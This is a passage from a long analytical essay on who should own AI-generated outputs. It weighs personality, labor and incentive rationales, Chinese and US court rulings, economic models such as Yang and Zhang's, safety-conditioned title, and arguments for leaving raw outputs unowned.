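The Harvard note argues that American copyright is nevertheless rooted in personality. In 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that three circus posters qualified for copyright, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that even modest art contains "something irreducible, which is one man's alone". He added that other people's desire to copy the posters was enough to show that the posters had worth. The note, following the legal scholar Barton Beebe, argues that later courts followed this commercial test and overlooked the personal one. The commercial test would favor the shredder firm, because its rival wanted the manual enough to copy every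 word.

The note adapts an example from the Supreme Court's 1991 decision on telephone directories to revive the personal test. Two poets who know nothing of each other write the same poem, and both poems count as original. The note then replaces one poet with an AI system and argues that anyone who hesitates to protect the AI's poem must think copyright protects human creation, not creativity as such. The example will persuade only readers who already hesitate. It also settles few real disputes, because a person usually wrote a prompt and the note takes no position on whether the current bar for originality is too high or too low.

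### Who has a claim to an AI output

If ownership follows personality, it depends mainly on how far an output carries out one person's choices. In *Protecting AI-Generated Images as Works of Fine Art in China*, Lin (2025) describes the creator, on this theory, as the person who controls both the conception and the execution of a creative plan. Someone using a pen controls both. With many generative systems, the user decides what the output should show and the developer's design determines how it takes shape. Neither has a complete plan, and they never discuss one, so they are not joint authors either.

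In *Digital Alchemy?*, Zhang, Fan and Guo (2025) propose combining a test of originality with a test of how much control a person had. They would hold professional creators to the existing copyright standard and deal with people who use AI for practical purposes mainly through more flexible fair use rules. The shredder firm would fall into the second group.

The strength of a user's claim therefore depends on how much personal judgment they put into the output. Someone who revises a prompt for days, rejects most of the results and retouches the rest puts a lot into an image, while the employee who asked for a manual put in almost none. The developer has almost no claim to any single output, such as the manual, because nobody at the company knew it would exist. The deployer's claim is also slight, except to any template or standard warnings that its staff wrote.

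A developer that runs its own system is in a different position. In 2019 a court in Shenzhen protected a financial news article that the Chinese technology company Tencent had produced with its own program, Dreamwriter. Lin explains that the court found enough human control in the company's choice of data, templates and the conditions that triggered an article.

Ownership is harder to settle for the output of an *AI twin*, a replica of one person's mind that uses a language model to answer questions from that person's publications, emails, recordings and diaries. The entrepreneur Reid Hoffman and the philosopher Luciano Floridi have each created one. Suppose a stranger asks such a twin for a 1,000-word article. Wolters Kluwer's *Who Owns Outputs Generated with AI Twins?* describes three possibilities. The person behind the twin could claim the article on grounds of labor and personality,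 the stranger could claim it because new work needs an incentive, or it could belong to no one. The post compares authorship to death, which doctors now define in several ways for different purposes. It proposes asking separately who supplied the knowledge, who controlled the process, who takes responsibility for the final version and who should receive the money.

The personality argument does not give the person behind the twin a strong claim to own the article. It may sound exactly like her, but she made none of the choices in it and might disagree with every line. She does have a strong interest in whether readers take it for her own speech. In Kant's terms, a stranger who publishes it under her name without permission is speaking for her without authority, and this would be wrong even if the article were in the public domain.

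Radin's test leads to a similar result. Losing the twin might hurt its owner in a way that money could not repair, but losing one of its answers would not. Hegel's theory suggests a limit on selling the twin. He thought people could sell individual products of their skill, or their labor for a limited time, but that selling all their work would mean handing over their personality. Selling exclusive control of a twin that can keep writing in the seller's style comes uncomfortably close to this.

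### Proof of control in Chinese courts

Chinese courts have done the most to turn this rationale into a working test for AI images, though they do not follow it strictly. In a 2020 case about photographs taken by a camera on a balloon, an appeal court required less than the "personal touch" the trial court had demanded. In AI cases, however, judges have looked for signs of an individual's choices.

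The leading case is the Beijing Internet Court's *Li v Liu* (2023). Li made a picture with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and posted it on social media. Liu removed Li's watermark and used the picture to illustrate a poem. Li sued for a public apology and 5,000 yuan, relying partly on the right to be credited as the author. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Copyrightability of AI-Generated Content in China and the US* (2025), the court found that Li had selected and arranged more than 150 prompts, set the parameters and made adjustments until the picture matched his idea. It held that the picture was a work and that Li was its author.

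According to Lin, the prompts were keywords, about 30 for what the picture should contain and 120 for what it should avoid, and Li had copied 119 of the 120 from other people. Li also used a version of the model that someone else had adapted. His case for authorship therefore rests on about 31 terms of his own and his choices among the results.

A court in Zhangjiagang, in eastern China, came to the opposite conclusion about a chair in March 2025. A designer had used Midjourney to make images of a butterfly-shaped chair with a jelly-like texture, and had posted them along with the prompts. Furniture companies expressed interest but could not agree terms with the designer. They then typed the same prompts into Midjourney and sold a chair based on the results. The court ruled that the designer's contribution was too small for copyright. The similarity of the companies' pictures might suggest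 that the prompts had some control over the outcome. The U.S. Copyright Office had concluded that prompts control little after its own experiment, in which reusing a prompt produced a very different picture.

Prompts are not necessarily protected as written works either. *공들인 프롬프트, 회사 권리가 될 수 있는가* (정, 2026), a Korean lawyer's column on whether companies can own their prompts, describes a Shanghai ruling from November 2025. An art company claimed copyright in six prompts that combined an Art Nouveau style, deep-sea creatures and mirror symmetry. The court found that the prompts merely listed conventional elements and showed no individuality, but it accepted that a prompt with a narrative structure or unusual language might qualify.

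The Beijing Internet Court has since required people who claim an AI image to prove their creative effort by explaining their idea, their prompts and how they selected and changed the results, and by submitting evidence. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort* reports the decision, which the court announced in September 2025 after a higher court had upheld it. A creator named Zhou claimed an AI image of a crystal cat pendant but had kept no record of making it. Zhou tried to recreate the image during the lawsuit, but the court found that this evidence merely described the finished picture. One of the judges, Wang Yanjie, advised creators to keep detailed records and urged the industry to make AI systems' output easier to trace.

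Larger productions can pass the test. A court in Wuhan ruled for a company that had made a 47-episode drama with AI assistance, according to 经视直播's *湖北首例AI短剧著作权侵权案宣判* (2026). A competitor had copied the whole series a day after its release, changed the title and inserted advertisements. These are mostly lower-court decisions, and judges may soon have less room to differ. ChinaTechNews' *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Guidelines* (2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidelines on AI disputes, including copyright, in September 2026.

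### Control, responsibility and care

On Kant's account, publishers could disclaim responsibility for a book only because its author was responsible for it. A company that publishes a raw output has no author to point to, so by that reasoning it must either answer for the text itself or admit that no one does. Lin suggests that a similar concern may help explain why Chinese judges treat users as authors. A person is then always responsible for the content, and regulators can treat it like anything else that people post. In July 2026, China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reported a ruling consistent with this approach.

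Authorship is still a weak basis for responsibility. Kant meant that authors must acknowledge a speech as their own, which is a weaker duty than compensating someone for an injury. People can also avoid the role by not claiming it. A firm whose manual has caused an injury can choose not to assert copyright, and a fraudster does not sign his work. A person with an AI twin would find this harder, because if she claims everything it writes as an extension of herself, she can hardly disown its dangerous advice.

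A rule that owners must prove control could affect safety more directly, by changing which records users keep. After the pendant case, users in China have a reason to save their prompts, drafts and edits. Those records would help an investigator find out how the steps on page six ended up in the wrong order. They might also show that someone at the firm had read the page and missed the mistake. A firm that fears injury claims more than copying might therefore prefer to keep no records.

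The rule also encourages people to read and change what a system produces, but the changes that earn ownership are not always those that prevent harm. For example, a designer gains some copyright by rewriting the introduction in a livelier style without changing page six, while an engineer who puts two steps back in the right order prevents injury to the customer's fingers but adds almost nothing that copyright protects.

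Users who need to prove control should also prefer tools that follow detailed instructions closely. Such tools are safer in that they make fewer mistakes, but without other safeguards they would follow harmful instructions just as closely.

The personality claim weakens as AI systems do more by themselves. A user who approves each page of a document has a better case than one who tells an AI agent to produce a firm's entire product literature overnight. In principle, this gives companies a reason to keep people involved, but the strength of that reason depends on what ownership is worth. The South China Morning Post reported that the court in *Li v Liu* awarded an apology and 500 yuan, about $70. If a user expected to sue over one image in a hundred and win that amount each time, proof of control would be worth 5 yuan an image, about 70 cents, before legal costs. That might pay for software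 that saves prompts automatically, but not for several minutes of a person's attention.

Ownership is worth far more to the makers of a drama series, who sell the series itself, than to the shredder firm, which loses little if its manual is copied. But the series makers already have commercial reasons to check their work. Companies can also protect valuable material in other ways. The Korean column recommends treating good prompts as trade secrets and covering them in contracts, and neither method depends on how closely a person supervised the output.

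Developers have even less to gain. They own almost none of the outputs, so a safer output does not give them a more valuable right. They can, however, sell features that help customers prove control, such as automatic logs, version histories and finer editing. Logs might help investigators trace misuse, but testing whether a model will help with cyberattacks, or training it to refuse, would not strengthen a customer's copyright.

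## The incentive rationale: ownership as a spur to investment

While the labor and personality rationales base ownership on how a work came about, the incentive rationale bases it on what people will do if they expect to own the result. Nobody has to prove effort or self-expression, so a company that never saw the shredder manual could own it, provided that allowing this led to more or better manuals.

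### Costly to write, cheap to copy

The standard argument comes from *An Economic Analysis of Copyright Law* (Landes and Posner, 1989), which divides the cost of a book into two parts. The "cost of expression" covers the author's time and the publisher's editing and typesetting, and it stays the same however many copies sell. The rest is the cost of printing and distributing each copy. A book gets written only if the expected revenue, less the cost of the copies, covers the cost of expression. Without copyright, anyone could buy one copy and reprint it, so the price would fall to the cost of making a copy and nobody would recover the cost of expression.

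Suppose a publisher is considering a repair handbook for garden machines. Writing it costs $10,000, and each copy costs $2 to print. Over ten years, 2,000 gardeners would pay $12 for it and another 1,000 would pay $5. If the publisher owns the text, it charges $12, takes in $20,000 above its printing costs, and makes a $10,000 profit. If anyone may reprint the text, the price drops toward $2, and a publisher who foresees this won't commission the handbook.

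Ownership also means that the 1,000 gardeners who would have paid $5 for something that costs $2 to print go without it, a loss of $3,000. Landes and Posner called the balance between access and incentives the central problem in copyright law. They added that strong protection can even reduce the number of new works, because authors borrow from earlier authors and would have to pay for permission or take care to avoid copying.

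Copying is less of a threat when copies are poor or slow to appear, when contracts restrict buyers, or when authors profit in other ways, as professors do when publications raise their salaries. Landes and Posner thought these factors too weak to justify abolishing copyright, partly because copiers can wait to see which books succeed while publishers have to pay for the failures too. But they conceded that it may be hard to tell whether copyright does more good than harm.

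### When writing costs almost nothing

Now suppose an AI system writes the handbook for $50. If sales are spread evenly over the ten years, the publisher earns $2,000 a year above its printing costs. It would recover the $50 after about nine days of exclusive sales, compared with five years for a handbook by a human author. The publisher's head start over copiers would probably last nine days without any legal right. Ten years of ownership would still shut out the 1,000 poorer gardeners, without giving the public anything it would not have had anyway.

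*Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (Lutes, 2025), a volume by economists whom the U.S. Copyright Office convened, states the general rule that if the fixed cost of making AI works is low enough, copyright is unnecessary and its cost to the public is a pure loss. The volume also treats the displacement of human works as a drawback of AI outputs, and describes the size of the remaining fixed costs as largely unstudied.

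*Intellectual Property and Creative Machines* (de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Waldfogel, 2024) distinguishes the cost of creating a work from the cost of developing it into a product. Many people write novels they never publish, so they need no encouragement to create. Filming a script or testing a drug takes a large investment, which a company may not make if others can copy the result. AI makes creation cheaper but may not reduce development costs.

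For the handbook, development might mean paying mechanics $8,000 to carry out every repair, correct the steps and photograph the work. That brings the total to $8,050, which the publisher needs about four years of exclusive sales to recover. A rival that copies the corrected handbook avoids the $8,000 expense.

The incentive rationale bears most directly on safety through testing, because checking instructions for dangerous mistakes is a development cost. Title helps a publisher that tests its handbook recover that cost. But copyright protects the wording and not the facts, so a rival could have an AI system reword the corrected steps and sell them in the right order without infringing. If buyers cannot tell the difference, a publisher that skips the mechanics' tests benefits just as much from title, and it saves $8,000.

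Development costs are also a weaker argument for owning *raw* outputs than they first appear, because developing a work usually means that people add to it, and American law already protects what they add. A studio that filmed an AI-written script would own its film, but another studio could film the same script. This gap in protection is widest when companies spend heavily before anyone has added much, for example on buying a script and planning a production around it.

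De Rassenfosse and colleagues nevertheless think it extremely unlikely that refusing all protection is best for society. Ownership makes it easier for creators to sell their works to people who develop them. Refusal also encourages people to use AI only in ways that preserve their claims, or to hide that they used it. Cuntz, Fink and Stamm (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, expect refusal to change the kind of work produced more than the amount. Cheap works would keep appearing, while producers of expensive ones, such as blockbuster films, might avoid AI and keep hiring writers and actors.

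Developers may also invest less in building AI systems if customers cannot own the outputs, because those customers may pay less for the systems. De Rassenfosse and colleagues point out that this effect depends on the business model, since a developer that sells its system as an online service can set its own price for access. Cuntz and colleagues warn of the opposite danger, that developers with too much control could hold up the people who build on their models.

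### Which party should hold title

If ownership is meant to encourage investment, it should go to the party whose investment depends on it most. The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed this idea in the 1980s to explain why some firms merge and others only sign contracts. In their theory, no contract can cover everything that might happen, and the owner of an asset has *residual control rights*, the power to decide in the cases the contract leaves open. Hart says in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, that there is an efficient way to allocate these rights, as there is for any other good.

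Ownership matters because people bargain again after they have invested. An owner can threaten to take the asset elsewhere, so the owner gets more of the gains and has more reason to invest. The other party expects a smaller share and invests less. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, explain that it is better to concentrate ownership in the hands of the party whose investment matters more.

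Suppose the deployer of the document-writing product could add $50,000 to the value of the shredder firm's manuals by spending $30,000 to adapt the product to the firm's machines. The firm could add $16,000 by spending $10,000 on better records of its machines. Neither can describe its work precisely enough for a court to enforce a promise to do it. Suppose also that whoever owns the manuals keeps the whole gain from its own investment, while the other party has to bargain and gets half the gain from its own.

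| Owner of the manuals | Deployer's return on $30,000 | Firm's return on $10,000 | Who invests | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | $25,000 | $16,000 | Firm only | $6,000 |
| Deployer | $50,000 | $8,000 | Deployer only | $20,000 |

In this example, the deployer should own the manuals because its investment is worth more. If the figures were reversed, the firm should own them. Under the theory, in the extreme case where an asset is productive only with one particular party, that party should own it because ownership would give nobody else any power (Halonen-Akatwijuka, 2016).

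Other ways of encouraging effort can replace ownership. VoxEU gives the example of trucking, where drivers can treat a truck well or badly and the firm can put more or less effort into finding efficient routes. Once an on-board computer tracks the driving, only the firm's effort still depends much on who owns the truck, so the firm should own it. The example suggests that ownership becomes less useful for encouraging care as monitoring improves.

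The **developer** makes by far the largest investment in the chain, but the theory asks how much that investment depends on title to outputs. A developer already owns its model, charges for access, and can cut customers off. Title to every manual would add little to that control, and it would put the shredder firm at risk. The firm needs the developer only until the manual exists, but a developer that owned the text could demand more money after the firm had printed 10,000 copies. The developer has a much stronger case for title when it keeps a system to itself and sells what the system makes, because its income then comes from the outputs.

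A **deployer** is usually in the same position as a developer, because subscriptions pay for its work. Its claim to own outputs is strong only when, as in the example, it tailors its work to one customer and no fee agreed in advance would repay that work, or when it sells finished outputs such as stock images.

That leaves the **user**, who checks the output, edits it, prints it and builds a product around it. These investments are specific to one output and would lose much of their value if someone else held title. Under the theory, the user should therefore own the output in most cases, even if typing the request took only a minute. The argument is still weak for the shredder firm, which needs a manual to sell shredders and would have one made even if rivals could copy it. Under the incentive rationale, no one should hold title to an output if no one's investment depends on it.

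An AI system could qualify only if ownership changed what it did, and the D.C. Circuit assumed that machines do not respond to incentives.

Dornis (2020), in *Artificial Creativity*, reached a similar conclusion and would give title to whoever has the "power of disposition" over the AI system, meaning the person who owns the machine, holds the software license, and can start and stop production. An employee who operates the system would not get title. Giving title to the programmer would separate ownership of a painting from the right to reproduce it, and would tempt buyers of the system to underreport how many works it had made.

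Dornis argued that developers would be rewarded even if customers owned the outputs. If owning the outputs makes a system worth $100 a year more to a customer, the seller can charge up to $100 more for it, though competition between developers would leave some or all of that gain with customers. Dornis's test is hard to apply to an online service, where the developer or a cloud company owns the machines and the subscriber decides what to make. But his practical reasons still support ownership by the subscriber, who will sell or use the output.

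### Yang and Zhang's two-period model

Economists have built few formal models of these effects. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu 2026) names two early ones, of which only *Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang 2024, revised December 2025) deals with the ownership of outputs. In that model, lawmakers set two variables. The first, *f*, is the payment an AI company owes for each human work it uses in training. The second, *φ*, is the protection AI-made works get as a fraction of what human works get, so 1 means equal treatment.

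In the first period, an AI company offers a model of a given quality, and each creator decides whether to work by hand, use AI, or make nothing. In the second, the company trains a better model on the human works available and sets a price, and creators choose again. Creators own what they make with the model. Competition is strong enough that the company only breaks even.

A good work is worth 1 to consumers and a bad one is worth 0. Creators' expected earnings, after costs, are

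by hand: βx − c_H

with AI: φβ[λX + (1 − λ)x] − c_A − p

where *x* is the creator's skill, from 0 to 1, which is also the chance that a work made by hand turns out well. *X* is the quality of the model, and *λ* is how far the result depends on the model and not on the creator. *β* is the share of a good work's value that copyright lets its owner collect. The costs are *c_H* by hand and *c_A* with AI, plus the company's price *p*, which is zero in the first period.

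In their illustrations, Yang and Zhang set β and λ at 0.6, c_H at 0.3 and c_A at 0.05, and often set the model's initial quality at 0.4. With protection at 0.5, a creator with a skill of 0.9 earns 0.24 by hand and 0.13 with AI. A creator with a skill of 0.4 would lose 0.06 by hand but earn 0.07 with AI. In general, the most skilled people work by hand, those in the middle use AI, and the least skilled make nothing, although any of these groups can be empty.

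The effect of protecting outputs depends on how much unused training data exists. Suppose the company has none left and can train for free on whatever good work people make by hand in the first period. The formulas then give these results:

| Protection of AI works (φ) | Make nothing | Use AI | Work by hand | Model quality in period two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 23% | 30% | 47% | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 67% | 33% | 0.85 |
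| 0.75 | 0% | 85% | 15% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.40 |

Stronger protection makes AI tools more attractive, so more people use them. But the people who switch stop supplying the human work that would have improved the next model. At full protection nobody works by hand, and the model does not improve.

Paying for training data can offset this by giving skilled people another reason to work by hand. Yang and Zhang find that a moderate payment improves the model's quality most, because a very high one leads the company to stop buying data. When training costs money, protecting outputs also improves the model up to a point, since customers will pay more for a better tool. Beyond that point, the shortage of human work outweighs this benefit.

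If old training data is plentiful, free training raises creators' income and total welfare, and stronger protection of outputs always raises creators' income. Consumers may still lose from stronger protection, because creators collect a larger share of each work's value and some skilled people switch to cheaper but worse methods.

These results bear on Thaler's argument that refusing copyright would discourage people who build AI systems. Yang and Zhang conclude that the law should protect outputs as little as possible if training is free, data is scarce and the goal is better AI. The American rule denying copyright to raw outputs might therefore help developers in the long run.

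That conclusion depends heavily on assuming that only good human works improve an AI model. Yang and Zhang say their main results hold as long as human work is more useful than AI work for training, and they acknowledge that feedback from users helps too. Developers also improve models through better training methods and through practice on tasks whose answers a computer can check. If the next model needs less new human writing, protecting outputs would hold it back less. Yang and Zhang's model also assumes that courts can tell AI works from human ones.

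The model does not address who should own the output, because ownership always goes to the creator who uses the tool. It also does not address what AI companies do with higher profits, because the company in the model never makes any.

### Harm to people outside the market

The most important omission for safety in Yang and Zhang's model is harm to third parties. The model defines social welfare as the company's profit plus creators' income plus consumers' benefit. A bad work is worth nothing in the model but never hurts anyone, so a shredder manual that causes a customer to lose two fingers counts the same as a dull poem.

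Adding harm to the example shows how much this matters. In the first period, raising protection from 0.25 to 0.75 increases welfare from 0.32 to 0.40, because more people make something and they do it at lower cost. It also increases the number of bad works from 29 to 51 for every hundred creators. If the average bad work did harm worth more than about 0.36, slightly over a third of the value of a good work, the weaker protection would be better. Most bad poems and pictures do far less harm, but a wrong repair instruction or a flaw in the code for a medical device could do far more.

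The example still leaves out care. Creators choose how to make a work, and the company chooses the quality of its AI model, but neither checking the work nor making the model safer is among their choices. A better model here is one more likely to produce work that people want to buy, whether or not it refuses to help with fraud. Adding liability would change the creators' choices, because a person who expected to pay for mistakes would either check the work or avoid making it.

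### Title on condition of safe conduct

The incentive rationale can justify giving ownership of AI outputs to any party if doing so brings enough useful investment, even if that party will never pay for harm.

That flexibility also lets lawmakers attach conditions. If ownership is a reward for useful conduct, the law could offer it only to people who take care. De Rassenfosse and colleagues describe the rules for protecting AI works as a possible way to steer people toward beneficial uses of the technology, though they do not propose a safety condition.

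Dornis proposed a conditional right in AI-made works. Owners would have to disclose, at the latest when they sued, that an AI system had made the work. In return, the court would presume that they owned it, but anyone who lied would forfeit all rights. The same procedure could also cover safety. A publisher that sued a copier would lose unless it showed that someone competent had tested the instructions.

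The closest existing parallel is *test data protection* for medicines. A company must give its clinical trial results to a regulator, and for some years rivals may not rely on them to get their own versions approved. According to Cuntz and colleagues, this encourages companies to run trials of compounds that may not qualify for a patent. The right rewards testing, whoever or whatever invented the drug, so it would work just as well for a drug designed by an AI system.

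The parallel fails in several ways, beginning with enforcement. A regulator must examine the evidence and approve a drug before it can be sold, but nobody has to approve a shredder manual. The U.S. Copyright Office could demand proof of testing when an owner registers a work, but its staff are not engineers. If the question were left to the courts, they would examine only the few works over which someone sues.

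Another difficulty is that ownership may be worth less than the test costs. Exclusive sales of a successful medicine can repay years of trials. But if testing the shredder manual costs $300 and the right to stop copying is worth $50 to the firm, the firm will skip the test and give up the title. As with proof of control in China, the testing condition would matter mainly for works sold as products in themselves.

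Failing the condition also has opposite effects for drugs and copyright. A drug that a regulator rejects stays off the market, but a dangerous manual that a court denies copyright enters the public domain, where anyone may copy it, mistakes included. An owner who discovered the mistake could have used the copyright to make a rival stop distributing the manual. To avoid this, the law would have to let owners stop others from copying even if they failed the condition, and take away only their right to damages or profits.

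A condition on the user would also miss the developers, who are best placed to make the model safe. Lawmakers could instead grant title only to outputs from models whose developers met a safety standard. Customers who wanted title would then prefer those models, and the developers could charge more for them. If title were worth $2 a document to a company that produced 100,000 documents a year, a certified developer could charge that company up to $200,000 a year more than an uncertified one. This version is the most likely to affect safety training and testing, because a single standard would cover every output of the model. The incentive would still depend on customers who care about title, and people planning fraud or an attack don't care about it.

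American law has also used protection from liability as a reward. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act shields internet service providers and hosting sites from copyright damages over what their users post, if they meet certain conditions. A similar shield for AI companies would be worth much more to them than title to outputs, since a single large judgment could exceed the value of all the copyrights in those outputs. But the victims would bear the losses. Lutes describes how the act left copyright owners to pursue many small infringers instead of a few large companies, which made enforcement more expensive and less common. A shredder customer who could sue only the person who typed the prompt would be in the same position, whereas denying title to a careless firm takes nothing from the customer.

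## The case for leaving AI outputs unowned

The incentive rationale leaves an output unowned if nobody's investment depends on owning it. Some legal scholars would go further and leave every raw output unowned, whatever it cost to produce. According to Publishers Weekly's *New government report addresses copyrightability of AI works*, about half of the more than 10,000 comments the U.S. Copyright Office received addressed whether outputs qualify for copyright, and the vast majority of those agreed that material made wholly by AI does not.

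### Who has to prove what

Elmahjub (2025) makes the fullest argument in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*. It starts from the premise that copyright is an exception, granted by the legislature, to the rule that anyone may use what others have written or drawn. People who want a new right therefore have the burden of showing that the public would gain from it. Elmahjub thinks lawmakers have lost sight of this. The first American copyright statute, in 1790, covered only maps, charts and books. Congress added photographs in 1865, sound recordings in 1971 and computer programs in 1980, and people now tend to ask why a new kind of work should not have protection.

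Elmahjub then argues that all three rationales fail for raw outputs for the same reason: the AI system breaks the link between what a person intends and the words or lines that result. The same prompt can produce very different pictures, as the Copyright Office found when it reran its prompt for a cat. The user's labor therefore goes into steering the system, and the picture does not reflect the user's will in any detail. The machine needs no incentive, and developers already earn money in other ways.

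Elmahjub also answers several objections. Some might say that people need a reason to polish raw outputs, but Elmahjub replies that they can own their edits and that customers already pay more for polished work. Others might say that ownership would bring in money for the people whose work trained the model. Elmahjub answers that the title would go to the user, who did the least, and nothing would oblige the user to share the money. Another option is a weaker right, like the one that protects a record producer's investment. Elmahjub says that this concedes the main point, that the work has no author, and would still force people to find owners and ask permission.

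The argument depends heavily on where it places the burden of proof. Someone who thinks labor creates a natural right would not accept that ownership must first benefit the public, although Locke also started from a world that everyone held in common. Elmahjub offers no figures to show that existing rewards are enough. They probably are for the shredder manual, but this is less certain for works that cost a lot to develop.

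### Authorship between people

In *The Death of the AI Author*, Craig and Kerr (2021) reach a similar conclusion without weighing incentives. They call the idea of an AI author a "category mistake". On their account, authorship is communication between people, and its whole point is to develop those people and their relationships, so a system that produces text is not taking part in it, however good the text is. The Copyright Office left room for its view of prompts to change as the technology changes, but Craig and Kerr think technical progress is irrelevant to whether a machine can be an author.

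Their argument is stronger against the machine's claim to authorship than against the user's. The shredder firm communicates with its customers through the manual, much as it would by reading the text aloud. Denying the firm authorship requires the further premise that an author must choose the words.

In *The AI-Copyright Trap*, Craig (2025) calls the feeling that someone must own a valuable thing the "if value, then (property) right" fallacy. The rival that copied the shredder manual benefited from something it did not pay for, which looks unfair. But Craig cites the legal scholar Wendy Gordon, who observed that no culture could exist if it banned all such free riding. For the same reason, Craig thinks copyright should neither reward the use of generative AI nor stop developers from training on other people's work, so she would reject most of the payments that the labor rationale seems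 to support.

*There's No Such Thing as a Computer-Authored Work* (Grimmelmann, 2016) rejects computer authorship for a more practical reason. In 1792 a publisher sold a game, doubtfully attributed to Mozart, in which players composed minuets by rolling dice. Nobody thought the dice were the author, and putting the same game on a phone doesn't make the phone the author. Grimmelmann suspects that people consider the computer a possible author only because they find it hard to choose between the programmer and the user.

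Elmahjub lists Grimmelmann among the defenders of the public domain, but Grimmelmann opposes any single rule for computer-generated works, which would include a rule that no one owns them. He counts six possible results when one person's work builds on another's, including sole ownership by either party, joint ownership and no copyright at all. The result depends on what each person contributed. If a program plays the same fireworks animation at every press of a key, its programmer is the author, while someone who writes a string quartet with notation software owns the quartet.

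### Could machines use up the possible works?

Some people fear that if raw outputs had owners, a company with enough computers could claim most of what anyone might want to create. *The Authorship Distraction* (2025) describes infinite generators that already stream new material around the clock and AI systems that can produce a professional song in less time than it takes to hear it. In Techdirt's *How Allowing Copyright On AI-Generated Works Could Destroy Creative Industries*, Glyn Moody relays a scenario from the newsletter writer Christopher Penn. Someone generates a billion short tunes and owns them all, and every songwriter then has to check new work against the catalog and pay if it matches.

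Damien Riehl and Noah Rubin have already built such a catalog, for the opposite purpose. Their program recorded every twelve-beat melody that can be made from eight notes, about 68.7 billion (8^12) in all, and they released the melodies to the public. As TechnoLlama's *Can someone copyright every possible melody* explains, they hoped that anyone who sued a songwriter over a tune would have to prove that the songwriter had not taken it from the free collection. According to All the Music's *471 billion melodies*, the project has since grown to that number. Isaacson, in *Recipe for Success*, doubted that the plan would work in court, partly because it is unclear whether the melodies have an author or are original.

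The arithmetic works for short melodies and almost nothing else. Suppose a technical writer had only two reasonable choices for each of 300 words in a manual. That would allow about 2 × 10^90 versions, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even though copyright also covers close imitations, no company could own a meaningful share of those versions. Grimmelmann similarly argued that a composer who uses dice and owns the result of one roll takes away only a tiny fraction of the possible works, and that anyone who likes the idea can roll again.

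Readers commenting on the Techdirt article raised a further legal defense. Copyright, unlike a patent, does not stop someone from using a work they created independently, so the owner of a catalog that nobody has heard has no valid claim. Other readers answered that a musician who cannot afford a lawyer may give in to a bad claim, and that online platforms often act on complaints without checking them properly. The danger is therefore real, but it comes mostly from the cost of disputes.

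Elmahjub's version of the worry is more persuasive because it does not require anyone to fill the space. Copyright arises automatically, so if raw outputs qualified for it, billions of texts and images would each have an owner whom nobody could identify. That would also make safety corrections harder to publish. A mechanic who notices that an unowned AI-written manual lists steps in a dangerous order can publish the whole text with the order corrected. If the manual had an owner, the mechanic would need permission and might not know whom to ask.

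### Where a blanket rule fails

The best economic reply comes from de Rassenfosse and colleagues, who think refusing all protection is very unlikely to be the best policy. Under their cost-benefit test, a complete refusal is justified only if the benefits of protection almost never exceed the costs. Someone who accepts Elmahjub's burden of proof could still meet it by justifying protection for one type of work at a time.

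Suppose a publisher has an AI system write 10,000 practice questions for nursing students, then pays nurses $60,000 to read them all and throw out those with wrong answers, leaving the rest unchanged. Elmahjub would let people own their edits, but the nurses made none. The publisher may own its selection of questions, but a rival could still copy half of them in a different order. Checking that changes nothing earns no copyright, even though it makes the product safe to use. Owning the questions themselves would help, but only against rivals that didn't have an AI system reword them.

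Another reply is that nobody can cleanly separate the human and machine parts of a work. A writer and a chatbot may pass a paragraph back and forth forty times, until nobody can tell who wrote which phrase. Grimmelmann doubts that the line is principled even in simpler cases. Someone who photographs a stormy sea owns the picture even though nobody arranged the waves, and copyright treats the photographer as the author of everything in the frame partly to avoid separating random events inside an artist's body from those outside it. The legal scholar Danny Friedmann accuses the Copyright Office of the same double standard that Jason Allen alleges in his lawsuit.

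Lemley (2024), in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down*, expects creativity to lie increasingly in asking the right questions rather than producing the answers. If so, people's main contribution would be ideas, which copyright does not protect. Patent law accommodates this kind of contribution more easily. Asay, in *Artificial Creators*, contrasts the Copyright Office with the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office, which accepts extensive use of AI as long as a human conceived the invention.

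These difficulties affect mixed works, but they do not give the shredder firm a claim, because its manual has no human part to separate. For mixed works, Elmahjub would have courts examine records of the creative process, much as the Beijing Internet Court does. But the burden of keeping records falls on people who admit to using AI. Someone who claims to have written everything without AI does not have to document anything unless a court asks.

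### The reason to hide that AI made it

Techdirt welcomes the fact that unowned works are worth less to a company like Disney, because this gives Disney a reason to keep employing artists. But the lower value also gives sellers a reason to pass off AI outputs as human work. Suppose an illustrator can sell exclusive rights to a drawing for $500, but can sell a raw output for only $100 because it comes with no exclusive rights. Lying about the output earns her an extra $400. If discovery would cost her $2,000, she gains on average whenever the chance of discovery is below one in five.

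De Rassenfosse and colleagues argue that this harms the public, because if everyone pretends that AI played little part in their work, policymakers cannot learn how people use it and so cannot design rules that distinguish good uses from bad ones. *Examining the Challenges of Intellectual Property in AI-Generated Productions* (2026) warns that companies may copy AI works freely on the pretext that nothing protects them. A copier could also claim that a human work was made by AI, and the real author would then have to prove that it wasn't.

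The disclosure rule described earlier, which the US Copyright Office set out in guidance in March 2023, is meant to prevent concealment. A court can disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave false information that would have led the office to refuse it. But each disclosure reduces what the applicant owns, and the office mostly has to take applicants at their word, even though an application by itself may reveal little about the use of AI. For example, the applications for *Zarya of the Dawn* and Jason Allen's prize-winning image did not mention the AI system. The office found out about the first from the artist's social media posts, and already knew about the second because the prize had made the news. Neither case shows an attempt to deceive, since both artists had talked publicly about using Midjourney and both applied before the office issued its guidance.

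The office receives roughly half a million applications a year. By January 2025, nearly two years after the guidance, it had registered only hundreds of works that contained AI material, or at most about one in a thousand applications. Some applicants probably hid their use of AI, but others may have used it only for small tasks that they did not need to disclose, and some people may never have tried to register AI work. The low count is therefore weak evidence of concealment, and better evidence is hard to get because successful concealment leaves none.

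### Labels, watermarks and finding the cause

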